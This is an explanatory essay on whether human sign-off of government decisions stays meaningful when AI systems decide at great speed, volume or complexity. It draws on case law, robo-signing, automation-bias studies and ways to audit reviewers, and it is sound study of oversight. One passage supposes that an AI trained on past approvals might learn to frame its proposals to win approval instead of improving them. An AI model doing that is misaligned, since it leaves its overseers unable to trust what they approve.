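# Whether human sign-off survives government administration by highly capable AI

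## What a human sign-off is and what highly capable AI changes

In government administration, a sign-off is a named person's formal approval of a decision, without which the decision does not take effect. That person, the signatory, may be a minister, a senior official or a caseworker in a local office. Sign-offs cover spending, licences, detention, surveillance and much routine business. Most governments now also use artificial intelligence (AI) in some of this work. Sign-off is fairly easy to maintain while software drafts, searches and sorts, and a person decides. It becomes difficult when an AI system makes the decisions itself, faster than anyone can read them, in numbers no office can handle, or through reasoning no official can follow.

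A signature serves four purposes, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. It gives someone a last chance to catch an error, gives the decision legal force, and establishes who is responsible. If the signatory is elected, it also indirectly expresses the public's consent. AI need not affect all four in the same way.

### Who signs, and what the signature does

British law on intercepting communications shows sign-off in its strictest form. Under Part 2 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a Secretary of State (the minister who heads a department) must personally decide whether to issue a warrant and, with narrow exceptions, must also sign it before it goes out.

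Most government decisions are not like this. In the *Carltona* case of 1943, the Court of Appeal upheld a civil servant's requisition of a factory under a power that belonged to the Commissioners of Works, rejecting the argument that a commissioner should have decided in person. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to them all personally, and that public business would stop if the law required them to. British courts have since generally treated a responsible official's decision as the minister's own, unless Parliament has required the minister to decide personally.

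In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held a detention order invalid because the wrong person had made the decision. The government had detained Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial in July 1973. A junior minister signed the order, which the legislation allowed, but the same legislation required the Secretary of State, then William Whitelaw, to make the decision himself. There was no evidence that Whitelaw had ever considered the case. The court therefore held that the detention was unlawful and quashed Adams's two convictions for trying to escape.

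The court relied mainly on the wording, which put making an order and signing it in separate paragraphs. It also considered the workload and the gravity of a power to detain people for a potentially unlimited time. The workload was evidently manageable, since Merlyn Rees, who became Secretary of State in March 1974, considered every such order personally. The court contrasted an earlier case about life prisoners, in which judges had let junior ministers set minimum terms, partly because there were so many prisoners to consider (274 in 1990). The number of decisions therefore already influences who the law expects to make them. None of these cases involved a machine, and the *Carltona* reasoning assumes that whoever decides in the minister's place is a responsible official.

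Parliament has since tried to undo the ruling's effects. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Professor Richard Ekins' research plays pivotal role in Troubles legislation reform*, two clauses of a new Northern Ireland Troubles Bill would replace existing statutory provisions while keeping their intended effect of securing the *Carltona* principle and blocking compensation claims. The Irish Times' *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment* (2026) reported that the bill had passed its second reading in the Lords by 3 December 2026. It is not yet law.

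### From the official to the voter

Behind the signature stands a chain. In Britain civil servants answer to ministers, ministers answer to Parliament for everything their departments do, and voters elect the House of Commons. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants* traces the best-known statement of the rule to 1954, when the agriculture minister, Thomas Dugdale, resigned over his ministry's handling of land at Crichel Down and accepted "full responsibility to Parliament" for his officials' mistakes. (The story is less pure than its reputation: the committee notes that Dugdale had taken a personal part in the land dealings.)

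The chain was under strain long before AI. Margaret Hodge, then chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee, told the Lords committee that the Home Office had 28 civil servants when the convention took shape and 34,000 by the time she gave evidence. She thought it was a mistake to hold one minister accountable for all of them. The Lords committee kept the convention anyway, arguing that if ministers could reply that they had not decided a matter themselves, Parliament would learn nothing, and ministers would disown failures while taking credit for successes.

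In practice, answering to Parliament means explaining, putting things right, apologising and, in serious cases, resigning. The Institute for Government's *Ministerial accountability* describes the sanctions as weak. A vote of no confidence in a single minister has no formal effect, and the prime minister judges whether anyone has broken the ministerial code. After the row over school exam results in 2020, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's top official left their posts, but the education secretary stayed.

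Three terms need separating here, because AI bears on them differently.

- **Accountability** is a relation in which someone must explain a decision to a forum that can question, judge and sanction them. Amber Rudd resigned as home secretary in 2018 after inadvertently misleading a parliamentary committee about targets for removing illegal immigrants.
- **Answerability** is the part of accountability that consists in giving reasons. A minister who writes back to an MP explaining why the department refused a visa has answered, whatever happens next.
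- **Liability** is legal exposure to damages or punishment. Adams has applied for miscarriage-of-justice compensation, according to the UK Parliament's *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), and he applied to a government department, not to the minister who signed.

A minister can take the blame in Parliament for an AI system's decision as easily as Dugdale did for his officials, but will find it harder to explain the decision if nobody in the department knows the reasons for it.

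### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe a person's role in overseeing an automated system in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which the system takes in information, decides and acts. If a system handles claims for housing support, an official *in the loop* approves each award before the system pays it. An official *on the loop* watches the system pay claims and steps in when something looks wrong. An official *over the loop* sets the system's aims and limits, such as how much error to tolerate and which applicants to favour when money is short, and reviews the results every few months.

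Only the first of these people signs off individual decisions. The second holds either a veto, the power to block or reverse a particular decision that otherwise takes effect, or a stop authority, the power to halt the whole system. The third approves a policy and may never see a case.

What the machine does also matters. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) insist on distinguishing prediction, recommendation, decision and execution in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A system can estimate an applicant's income without recommending an outcome, or recommend a refusal without making the decision. An agency can therefore automate prediction and recommendation and leave the decision to a person. The label "human in the loop" applies equally to that agency and to one where the official clicks "approve" on everything the system proposes.

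### Three separate strains

People debating AI and oversight tend to conflate three difficulties that have different causes. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether more time, more staff, or neither would help.

Speed is a problem when a decision loses its value before a person can consider it. Suppose an intruder is copying files from a benefits agency's network. A program that cuts off the affected computer within a second may save the records, but not if it has to wait for a duty officer's approval. Governments already run tools of this general kind. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, lists one whose title includes "AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement". Adding more duty officers would make no difference, since none of them can read an alert in a second. Approving the rule in advance and making the action easy to reverse can help.

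The problem of number arises when each decision can wait and is simple enough for a person to review, but there are too many to review them all. Brazil's Alice system scans public purchases for signs of fraud, error and waste. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits, about one for every 940 purchases, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). A competent official could read any one of those files, but reading all of them at ten minutes each would take about 32,000 hours, or the working year of some twenty people. That would be expensive but possible, and governments can also delegate (which *Carltona* permits), check a sample, or send only the doubtful cases to a person. Under this last approach, the system prompts no further check of a purchase it does not flag, so not flagging a purchase is in effect a decision that nobody signs.

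An official may struggle to understand an AI system's recommendation even with only one decision to review and plenty of time. Suppose a system recommends that an agency refuse a woman's disability benefit, and the official has her file and a free week. With an ordinary database query, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out, an administrator can trace the logic step by step. An AI system's reasoning may be hard to explain or even to reproduce. More capable systems add a second problem, because they may state their reasons plainly but base them on more evidence or longer chains of inference than the official can assess. More time or more colleagues might not help. The agency would have to use simpler models that people can inspect, test independently how often the system is right, or refuse benefits only on grounds it can state.

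Real systems can combine all three. The distinction still matters in practice, because a government that hires reviewers to deal with reasoning they cannot follow is using a solution to a different problem.

### What AI can do, and how far governments use it

By late 2026 the strongest AI systems can take a goal, break it into steps, use other software and work for long stretches with little supervision, alone or in teams. Such systems are usually called agentic AI. The OECD working group's *Governing with agentic AI* describes governments as starting to move towards them from tools that only support decisions.

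Everyday government use is much more modest. The OECD's survey, which has no data for the United States or Germany, found that 35 of the other 36 member countries used AI in at least one area of government. Thirty-one used it for internal processes, 27 in public services and only 13 in policymaking. Governments that used generative AI, the kind that writes text, most often used it to help staff with drafting and searching. The survey mostly describes 2023 and 2024, so it probably understates present use.

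A more recent count comes from the United States. In April 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, published an inventory of 3,611 AI uses across the federal government in 2025, 445 of them "high-impact", according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The total leaves out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies' national security work, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report much off-the-shelf AI in consolidated form instead of use by use. But it also counts projects that agencies have only planned or have already retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number deployed or piloted at 1,818.

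Growth since 2024 is harder to measure. It is 105% if the 2024 total was 1,757 uses, but 69% if it was 2,133, the figure in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 largely because the agency changed what it reports. The number of uses is also a poor measure of AI's role in decisions, because a tool that summarises memos and a tool that screens a million claims each count once.

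A human signature can reduce the safeguards around an AI system, whether or not the signatory adds anything. Agencies must meet minimum risk-management duties for "high-impact" uses, where AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. A system that advises an official, who then signs, may not get that label. Brookings found that agencies had downgraded 32 uses since 2024, more than half of them on the ground that AI was not the principal basis. Valerie Wirtschafter, who carried out the analysis, called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

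Some officials already doubt that they can keep a person in the loop. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, who wants AI tools to do the work "and then report back to us", with minimal privileges and under continuous monitoring. His complaint is that he has too few staff and too little contract support. At the same event, an official from US Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep humans in the loop.

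Governments have four broad options. They can keep sign-off as it is, with a person approving each decision, and accept delays, higher salary costs or less use of AI. They can move sign-off to a higher level, so that people approve the aims, trade-offs and limits an AI system works under and leave individual decisions to the system. They can keep the signature as a formality that law or custom still requires but nobody withholds in practice. Or they can drop human approval, with or without putting a veto or an off switch in its place. A government can choose different options for different decisions, since signing a detention order is a very different responsibility from signing a parking permit.

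## What makes a sign-off meaningful

A sign-off is meaningful when the person giving it has the information, competence, time and authority to refuse, and their judgement can change the outcome. A ceremonial sign-off is one that law or custom requires but nobody withholds in practice. Many government signatures fall between these extremes. A signature can also serve one of its four purposes while failing at another.

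### Four functions that can come apart

Suppose a minister must approve a £40 million contract for flood defences, and an AI system has chosen which towns get them. A minister who reads the analysis before signing can catch errors, such as the same 300 houses being counted twice. The signature also gives the decision legal force, since the department cannot commit the money without it. It makes the minister responsible, so MPs know whom to summon if a wall fails. And because the minister belongs to an elected government, the signature indirectly expresses the public's consent to protecting these towns before others.

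Suppose the minister signs in the back of a car without opening the file. The contract is still valid and MPs can still summon the minister, but the minister has lost the chance to notice the 300 houses. Public consent is harder to judge, because the voters chose the government but the minister did not really choose the towns. Conversely, an engineer in the department might spot the double counting at once and get it corrected, yet have no power to sign anything.

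### What a person needs in order to oversee a system

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions under which a person oversees an AI system effectively. The conditions rest on the assumption that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, and describe what a person would need to do that.

The first condition is causal power, which means the person must be able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks this power if the stop button does not work or if colleagues routinely ignore the overseer's objections. Sterz and colleagues call such ineffective options "pseudo-options". The second condition is epistemic access, which they define as "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The overseer needs only enough knowledge to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.

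The third condition is self-control, the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Exhaustion can destroy it, as can a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. The last condition is fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person has the necessary power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to make the system's decisions worse.

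Sterz and colleagues leave competence off their list of conditions because they treat it as something that helps a person meet them. They also regard effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting requires.

For government sign-off to be meaningful, officials also need time, independence from the system's own account, and freedom to refuse without penalty. Sterz and colleagues treat these as influences on the original four conditions, but they are worth listing separately because a department largely controls them and an outsider can check them without guessing what an official was thinking.

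An official with only a few seconds for each case cannot learn enough about it. If the chance to override lasts only an instant, the official also loses the power to change the outcome.

Independence matters because people who see a system's answer first tend to adjust their own judgement towards it. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant becomes more likely to rate the risk as high and to notice facts that support that rating. Asking people to think about the case before they see the output seems to reduce the effect, although they like the system less. More capable AI can make officials more dependent by also summarising the file and drafting the reasons. An official who reads only the summary and reasons can check whether they are consistent, but will not notice that the summary leaves out a doctor's letter.

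Penalties for refusing can be quite small. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report after every override may let a bad output through if they doubt they could justify changing it. A missed target or a reputation for slowness could have the same effect. (Feeling accountable can also make people more careful, so abolishing the report is not obviously the answer.)

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, but legislators have postponed the Act's rules for such systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

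These conditions matter most for catching errors. The other functions need fewer of them, or different ones:

| Function | What the signatory needs | What the signatory can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | All seven conditions, to a degree that fits the stakes | Personal legal authority, if someone with authority listens |
| Giving legal force | Legal authority and the correct form; for some decisions, a conclusion actually reached | Usually, a good understanding of the case |
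| Fixing responsibility | For political accountability, a known name and a forum; for moral blame, causal power, epistemic access and self-control | Fitting intentions |
| Expressing public consent | A link to voters, real freedom to refuse, and a grasp of the main choice | Command of the technical detail |

The row on responsibility follows from Sterz and colleagues' argument that their first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. The three rightly leave out good intentions, since an official who could have stopped a wrongful eviction and did not bother is to blame. Political accountability requires much less, since ministers answer to Parliament even for decisions they never saw.

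Someone who signs off without a real choice may not even feel responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied people overseeing an AI system in a task that ended with a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

People disagree more about how much a signatory must understand before a signature can express public consent, and the entry in the table is only a minimum.

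### When the name and the decision belong to different people

*Carltona*, a 1943 case, lets officials decide in a minister's name. The minister may never have heard of the matter, so under this definition the minister's own approval is not meaningful. Yet few people think the arrangement is a sham, because an official has read the file and could have said no. Lord Greene's reasoning relied on this. He expected ministers to give important work to experienced officials, and he thought that a minister who gave it to someone too junior to do it competently would have to answer for that choice in Parliament.

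It therefore makes more sense to ask whether anyone in the chain meets the conditions than whether the person named at the bottom does. If an AI system replaces the official, a statute can supply the legal force and the minister can still answer for choosing the system, but there may be nobody left in the chain who considered the case.

A US president who uses an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature, is supposed to make the decision and delegate only the signing. Under the Constitution, a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". Justice Department lawyers concluded in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) that a subordinate may apply the signature on the president's instructions. They relied on the "principle of signatures", a common-law rule they traced back at least as far as an English case of 1632. Under that rule, a person can have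 someone else sign for them, and the signature is as binding as if they had written it themselves. The lawyers stressed that they were not suggesting the president could delegate the decision to approve the bill. President Obama later planned to use the procedure for a bill while he was out of the country, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does “Sign” Mean?*.

This is sensible law, but it makes a sign-off's validity depend entirely on a decision that outsiders may have no way to see, rather than on a signature that anyone can inspect. In June 2025 President Trump ordered an investigation into whether Joe Biden's aides had used an autopen to hide his cognitive decline, citing "serious doubts" about how aware Biden had been of actions taken in his name. Biden called the attacks false and said in a July interview that he had made every clemency decision himself, although for the largest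 groups of prisoners he had approved the criteria and not each name.

Reports conflict on whether the investigation has ended. A source in CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* said that prosecutors in Washington dropped it because they could not find a "legal hook", and the Washington Examiner's *DOJ quietly closes autopen investigation targeting Biden and aides* (2026) also reported the closure on 4 March. But CNN's Rabinowitz and Reid cited a senior Justice Department official who said that prosecutors were still looking at whether aides had gone beyond what Biden authorised.

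A good record of what aides put to Biden, and what he replied, might have settled the dispute. Handwritten signatures would not have, since a president can sign a paper without knowing what it says. The clemency grants also raised a separate problem with catching errors. *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) describes emails in which officials struggled to interpret and correct grants that had not gone through the Office of the Pardon Attorney. A president can be fully aware of a decision and have the right to make it, but still get the details wrong because nobody checked them.

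### When nobody has decided

An Australian tax case shows that a letter can go out in the right name without anyone having made the decision it announces. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest. He asked the office to waive the interest. The officer handling the request entered some details into a computer template for bulk letters, and the software produced a letter bearing a deputy commissioner's signature block. The office agreed in the letter to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, including estimated interest.

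The officer had not read the letter before it went out, and had not decided whether to waive anything. He mistakenly thought he lacked the authority to waive so much. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank to get a loan, and paid on time. The office later told him that it had sent the letter in error, and waived only a very small part of the interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled for the tax office by two to one. All three judges agreed that the letter, on its natural reading, settled the whole debt. But the majority held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression with no such mental process behind it, so there had been no decision. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair and might make it harder for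 people to rely on official letters, but thought such a mishap unlikely to happen often.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, doubted that such cases would stay rare as officials relied more on automated systems. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practice and whether people outside the agency would take the result for a decision. He saw no reason why the office should be able to disown a mistyped letter that the officer had dictated and then signed without checking. He also thought the expectation of a human mental process behind every decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

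The majority's rule protects the attractive idea that a person should actually make each official decision, but here it benefited the office, which was not bound by its own letter because its own officer had not been paying attention. If an official approved 500 AI-drafted letters with one click and formed no view on any of them, the majority's reasoning might allow the department to disown the letters it regrets and a citizen to attack the others on the same ground. How far a court would go is uncertain. The majority described their test as a general one that may not suit every issue, and said that anyone claiming that a letter had no conclusion behind it would usually need evidence.

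Legislatures can avoid this difficulty by declaring that a computer's output counts as an official decision. Kerr gave the example of section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a program's decisions as those of a government agency. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treats the minister as having made them.

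These "deeming" provisions separate the functions about as completely as possible. The decision has full legal force and a minister answers for it, but no human need have looked at the case. Section 495B of the Migration Act offers a partial remedy by allowing the minister to substitute a decision more favourable to the applicant if the program was not working correctly. It does not help someone treated badly by a program that worked as its designers intended.

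A deeming statute at least involves no pretence, because no official claims to have read the file. In the "robo-signing" scandal in American mortgage lending, signers claimed knowledge they did not have. To win a foreclosure case without a trial, a lender typically files an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the loan records. In depositions in 2009 and 2010, an employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed around 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, about one for every minute of working time, without checking most of what they contained. A court in Maine set aside a foreclosure judgment that rested on one of his affidavits, and the state's highest court upheld that ruling in 2011. In 2012, five large mortgage companies agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

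The difference lies in what the signatory claimed by signing, not in volume, which *Carltona* also copes with. A minister who signs an order authorises something, and the law can let another person, or a program, do that in the minister's place. Someone who signs an affidavit attests that they know certain facts, and if they don't know them, the statement is false, whoever authorised it.

The wording of an AI approval form affects what an official's sign-off means. Ticking a box marked "approved" authorises a decision, while ticking one marked "I have reviewed the evidence and agree with the recommendation" also makes a claim about what the official has done and thinks. An official who ticks the second box 300 times a day may well be making a false statement each time.

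### Does a signatory have to refuse sometimes?

A quicker test than checking seven conditions is to ask whether the signatory could in practice refuse. If not, the approval adds no judgement to the decision, whatever else it does. The test is good at exposing pseudo-options, and it still counts a refusal as possible when refusing would have serious drawbacks. Sterz and colleagues similarly note that an overseer who could halt a whole production line for no reason still has an option, even though it is a bad one.

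The test needs two adjustments, though. First, some signatories have no general discretion. A registrar must license every applicant who qualifies, so the test should be whether the registrar could refuse one who does not. Second, freedom to refuse is not enough by itself, since an official who refuses cases at random has that freedom, but their sign-off is useless.

It is harder to tell from outside whether refusal is a real possibility. The obvious statistic is how often the official refuses, but a rate of zero does not necessarily mean that the official would never refuse. Suppose an AI system gets a share *e* of cases wrong, and the official notices a share *d* of those errors. If the official never refuses a good decision by mistake, the expected number of refusals in *n* cases is *n* × *e* × *d*.

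Two officials each handle 1,000 cases. The first works with a system that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and notices every error. The second works with a system that is wrong 50 times in 1,000, and notices one error in fifty. Each can be expected to refuse about one case, and each has a 37% chance of refusing none. Their refusal records look the same, but the first official lets no errors through and the second lets through about 49. Counting refusals gives only the product of the system's error rate, *e*, and the share of errors the official notices, *d*, but the value of the signature depends on *d*.

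How well a system performs can also affect how well people check it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Sterz and colleagues note that this becomes especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other work. People who oversee a very good system may therefore check it poorly and be unprepared for the rare case that goes wrong.

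A power to refuse can work without anyone using it. Civil servants learn what a minister will reject and stop proposing it, so a minister who never refuses may still be powerful. Developers could get a similar result by training an AI system on past approvals, but it would be hard to know whether the system had learned to make better proposals or only to present its proposals in a way that officials approve.

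A good outcome also doesn't prove that anyone checked. Federal regulators who sampled foreclosure files during the robo-signing scandal found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans. Many of the unread affidavits may have been broadly right about the debt, but they did not protect a homeowner whose file was wrong.

Planting errors is the most direct way to tell the two explanations apart. A department can add fictional cases with known faults to an official's queue, much as airport security services project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. This measures *d* without knowing *e*. If an official is given 20 faulty cases and approves them all, the true detection rate is probably below about 14%, because someone who catches 14% of errors would miss all 20 only about one time in twenty. The exercise can also train officials, since practice on known errors can help people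 spot later ones.

Testing officials by planting errors has limits. Officials who know about the test may look harder than usual, and the planted errors have to resemble real ones. The main limit is that the department can plant only errors it knows how to recognise, so the test is weakest where no one there can follow the system's reasoning.

Time per case is easier to collect but also easier to misread. A very short time can show that nobody read the file, but a long one may only show that somebody left it open on a screen. Averages can also mislead, because an official who passes 60 easy cases in ten minutes and spends the next ten on two doubtful ones may be doing the job well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often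 tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline answers.

Written reasons used to be good evidence that an official had thought about a decision, because they took some thought to write. They are much weaker evidence now that the system making the recommendation can also draft the official's reasons for agreeing with it. They are somewhat better evidence if the official records a provisional view before seeing the recommendation, or mentions something in the file that the system's summary left out.

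A department also needs to estimate *e*, which it can do by having a separate team decide a random sample of approved cases afresh. Appeals are less useful for this because the people who appeal are not a random sample. If the team finds that 5% of the approvals were wrong and the signatory has refused nothing in a year, the signatory is not catching errors. If it finds almost none wrong, but the signatory has also approved every planted error, the decisions are good but the signature adds nothing to their quality. The department might still want the signature for legal force, or so that Parliament knows whom to call, but should not describe it as a safeguard against mistakes.

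## Whether officials can check decisions that are too fast, too many or too complex

A benefits agency whose AI system makes 200,000 decisions a day would need about 2,380 people to check them all. This assumes that each check takes five minutes and that each person works seven hours without breaks, completing 84 checks a day. A single official signing off on every decision would have about an eighth of a second for each, which is too short to read it.

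Many decisions would take an official more than five minutes to check. In a speech, Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, quoted a minister's claim that a typical housing development application comes with 4,000 pages of documents. At two minutes a page, one official would need 19 working days to read them.

A rich country could still afford 2,380 reviewers, and large welfare departments already employ many times that number. If the only aim is to catch errors, the case for hiring them depends on how many errors they would catch and how much harm those errors would otherwise do.

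### What a check is worth

The value of checking one decision is

*e* × *d* × *H* − *c* − *w*

where *e* and *d* are again the system's error rate and the share of errors the reviewer notices, and *H* is the harm that correcting an error averts. The cost of the reviewer's time is *c*, and *w* is the cost of making everyone wait.

Suppose that wrongly refusing a benefit does £2,000 of harm, that reviewers notice half of all errors, and that each check costs £3 in staff time and £1 in delay. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, the average check prevents £50 of harm for £4. If the system improves until it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and reviewers still notice half of the errors, the average check prevents only £1 of harm for the same £4.

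The value of a check shrinks in the same way as errors become rarer, even when the errors are catastrophic. If one decision in a million does £100 million of damage, perhaps by stopping payments to a whole region, a check that catches half of these errors is worth £50 per decision. If the rate falls to one in 100 million, the check is worth 50p per decision, although each error would still do as much damage.

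At 200,000 decisions a day and 250 working days a year, the agency would still face such a disaster every two years on average. Checking every decision would cost £200 million a year and prevent an expected £25 million of harm. The agency should instead spend money on finding the few decisions that could do so much damage and examining those properly.

Speed affects the formula through *w*. When a program has to cut off a hacked computer within a second, waiting five minutes for approval may do more harm than any mistake the reviewer could catch.

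The least certain input to the calculation is *d*. An agency can look up salaries and estimate harm, but it usually has little idea how many errors its reviewers notice.

### How well people catch an AI system's mistakes

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, a rule an agency can satisfy by adding a person who does almost nothing. The others stressed human discretion or asked for "meaningful" oversight.

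Green reached two conclusions. The first was that most research suggested people could not do what these policies asked of them. They followed bad advice, and when they overrode an algorithm they often made the outcome worse. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. The second was that the policies made faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt, and shifted blame from the leaders who chose them to the frontline staff who used them. (Green wanted institutions to take over the job of oversight from individual officials.)

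Later research complicates the first conclusion, because people catch some kinds of error much better than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. Some participants only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to correct them.

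The participants with the extra task made fewer corrections and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence of automation bias, along with the finding that people who liked AI corrected it less. But the extra task also made participants less likely to change figures that were already right, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% for the others. Both scores are only modestly above the 57% that someone would have scored by marking every figure as wrong. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference.

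The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of slips such as two confused digits, but 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for which figures were valid. If officials are similar, they will be more likely to notice a misspelt name than a misapplied regulation.

Officials may do better than online workers, who are paid little and have no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, all of which used experts doing tasks that suited their expertise. Expertise does not fully prevent the bias, though. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment with 27 radiologists. When the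 AI system's reading of a mammogram was wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, however experienced they were.

Training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer.

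In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and cadets did so in 3.9%, including trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 18% for the public and 8% for cadets, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrusted good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. The 45% figure is probably too high because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who so had nothing to change.

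Judges provide the best evidence against the idea that people rubber-stamp what a machine recommends. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges who see a computed risk score before deciding on bail or a sentence. Several studies found that judges often overrode the recommendation. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the recommendation about 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly with and without the score. Another study found that the scores' influence on sentencing declined over time.

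But officials who override a tool may not be correcting its errors. One study of 62 judges found that some outperformed the algorithm, apparently by making better use of facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, and were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor guide to misconduct on bail. The tools were also fairly crude. The randomised trial found that the tool alone made more mistakes than unaided judges did, so judges had good reason to ignore it sometimes. An official may be much less willing to override a system that is nearly always right and gives a persuasive argument each time.

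Evidence from child protection is more hopeful. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, in which some workers saw an algorithm's predictions while choosing which cases to investigate. Access to the predictions reduced hospital admissions linked to maltreatment. The workers directed more investigations towards children at greater risk without following the predictions mechanically, and Grimon and Mills estimate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. But these workers were making the decisions themselves, and an official who is asked to sign a finished decision has less reason to think the case through.

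Working conditions also affect whether officials use their power to refuse. According to the EDPS, advisers in Polish job centres could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but they had too much work and too little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That could be because the system is usually right, because the police rarely question it, or both.

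Most of this research concerns bad advice, but an AI system can also mislead people by leaving something out. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) compared experts labelling text with and without automatic suggestions. The median expert with suggestions found 58% of the important items that the system had not suggested, while the median expert without them found 74%. An official who receives a list of problems in a file may similarly stop looking for others.

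The value of a check also depends on how often reviewers overturn correct decisions. If the agency's system gets 5% of its 200,000 daily decisions wrong, reviewers who catch half the errors remove 5,000 of them. If they also overturn 1% of the correct decisions, they add 1,900 errors. If the system is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, the same reviewers remove 100 errors and add nearly 2,000. In that case, the public would be better off without the review unless a wrong override does much less harm than a missed error.

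Under some of the guidance in Green's survey, an official who agrees with an algorithm too often is not really overseeing it. But if the system is very accurate, officials who disagreed often enough to satisfy that guidance would do a great deal of damage.

Forms can shift the balance between the two kinds of mistake. Britain's Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend immigration enforcement action, including deportation. According to Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained the training materials, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The Home Office replies, in a statement published by Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff consider each one, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them.

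Beck and colleagues' results suggest that a rule like this would make officials reject fewer recommendations, good and bad alike. That may be harmless when the tool only decides which file to open next. But deporting someone by mistake is usually much worse than leaving a case for another look, so if officials must give written reasons for only one answer, it should be acceptance.

### Does checking mean doing the work again?

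In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper on policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review of general-purpose AI often makes no sense even in principle. An officer who receives a risk score from an older tool does not have to check how the tool works, and can add context it lacks. But general-purpose AI may write the whole analysis that the officer would have written. To find a mistake in it, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out, so a proper check saves no time.

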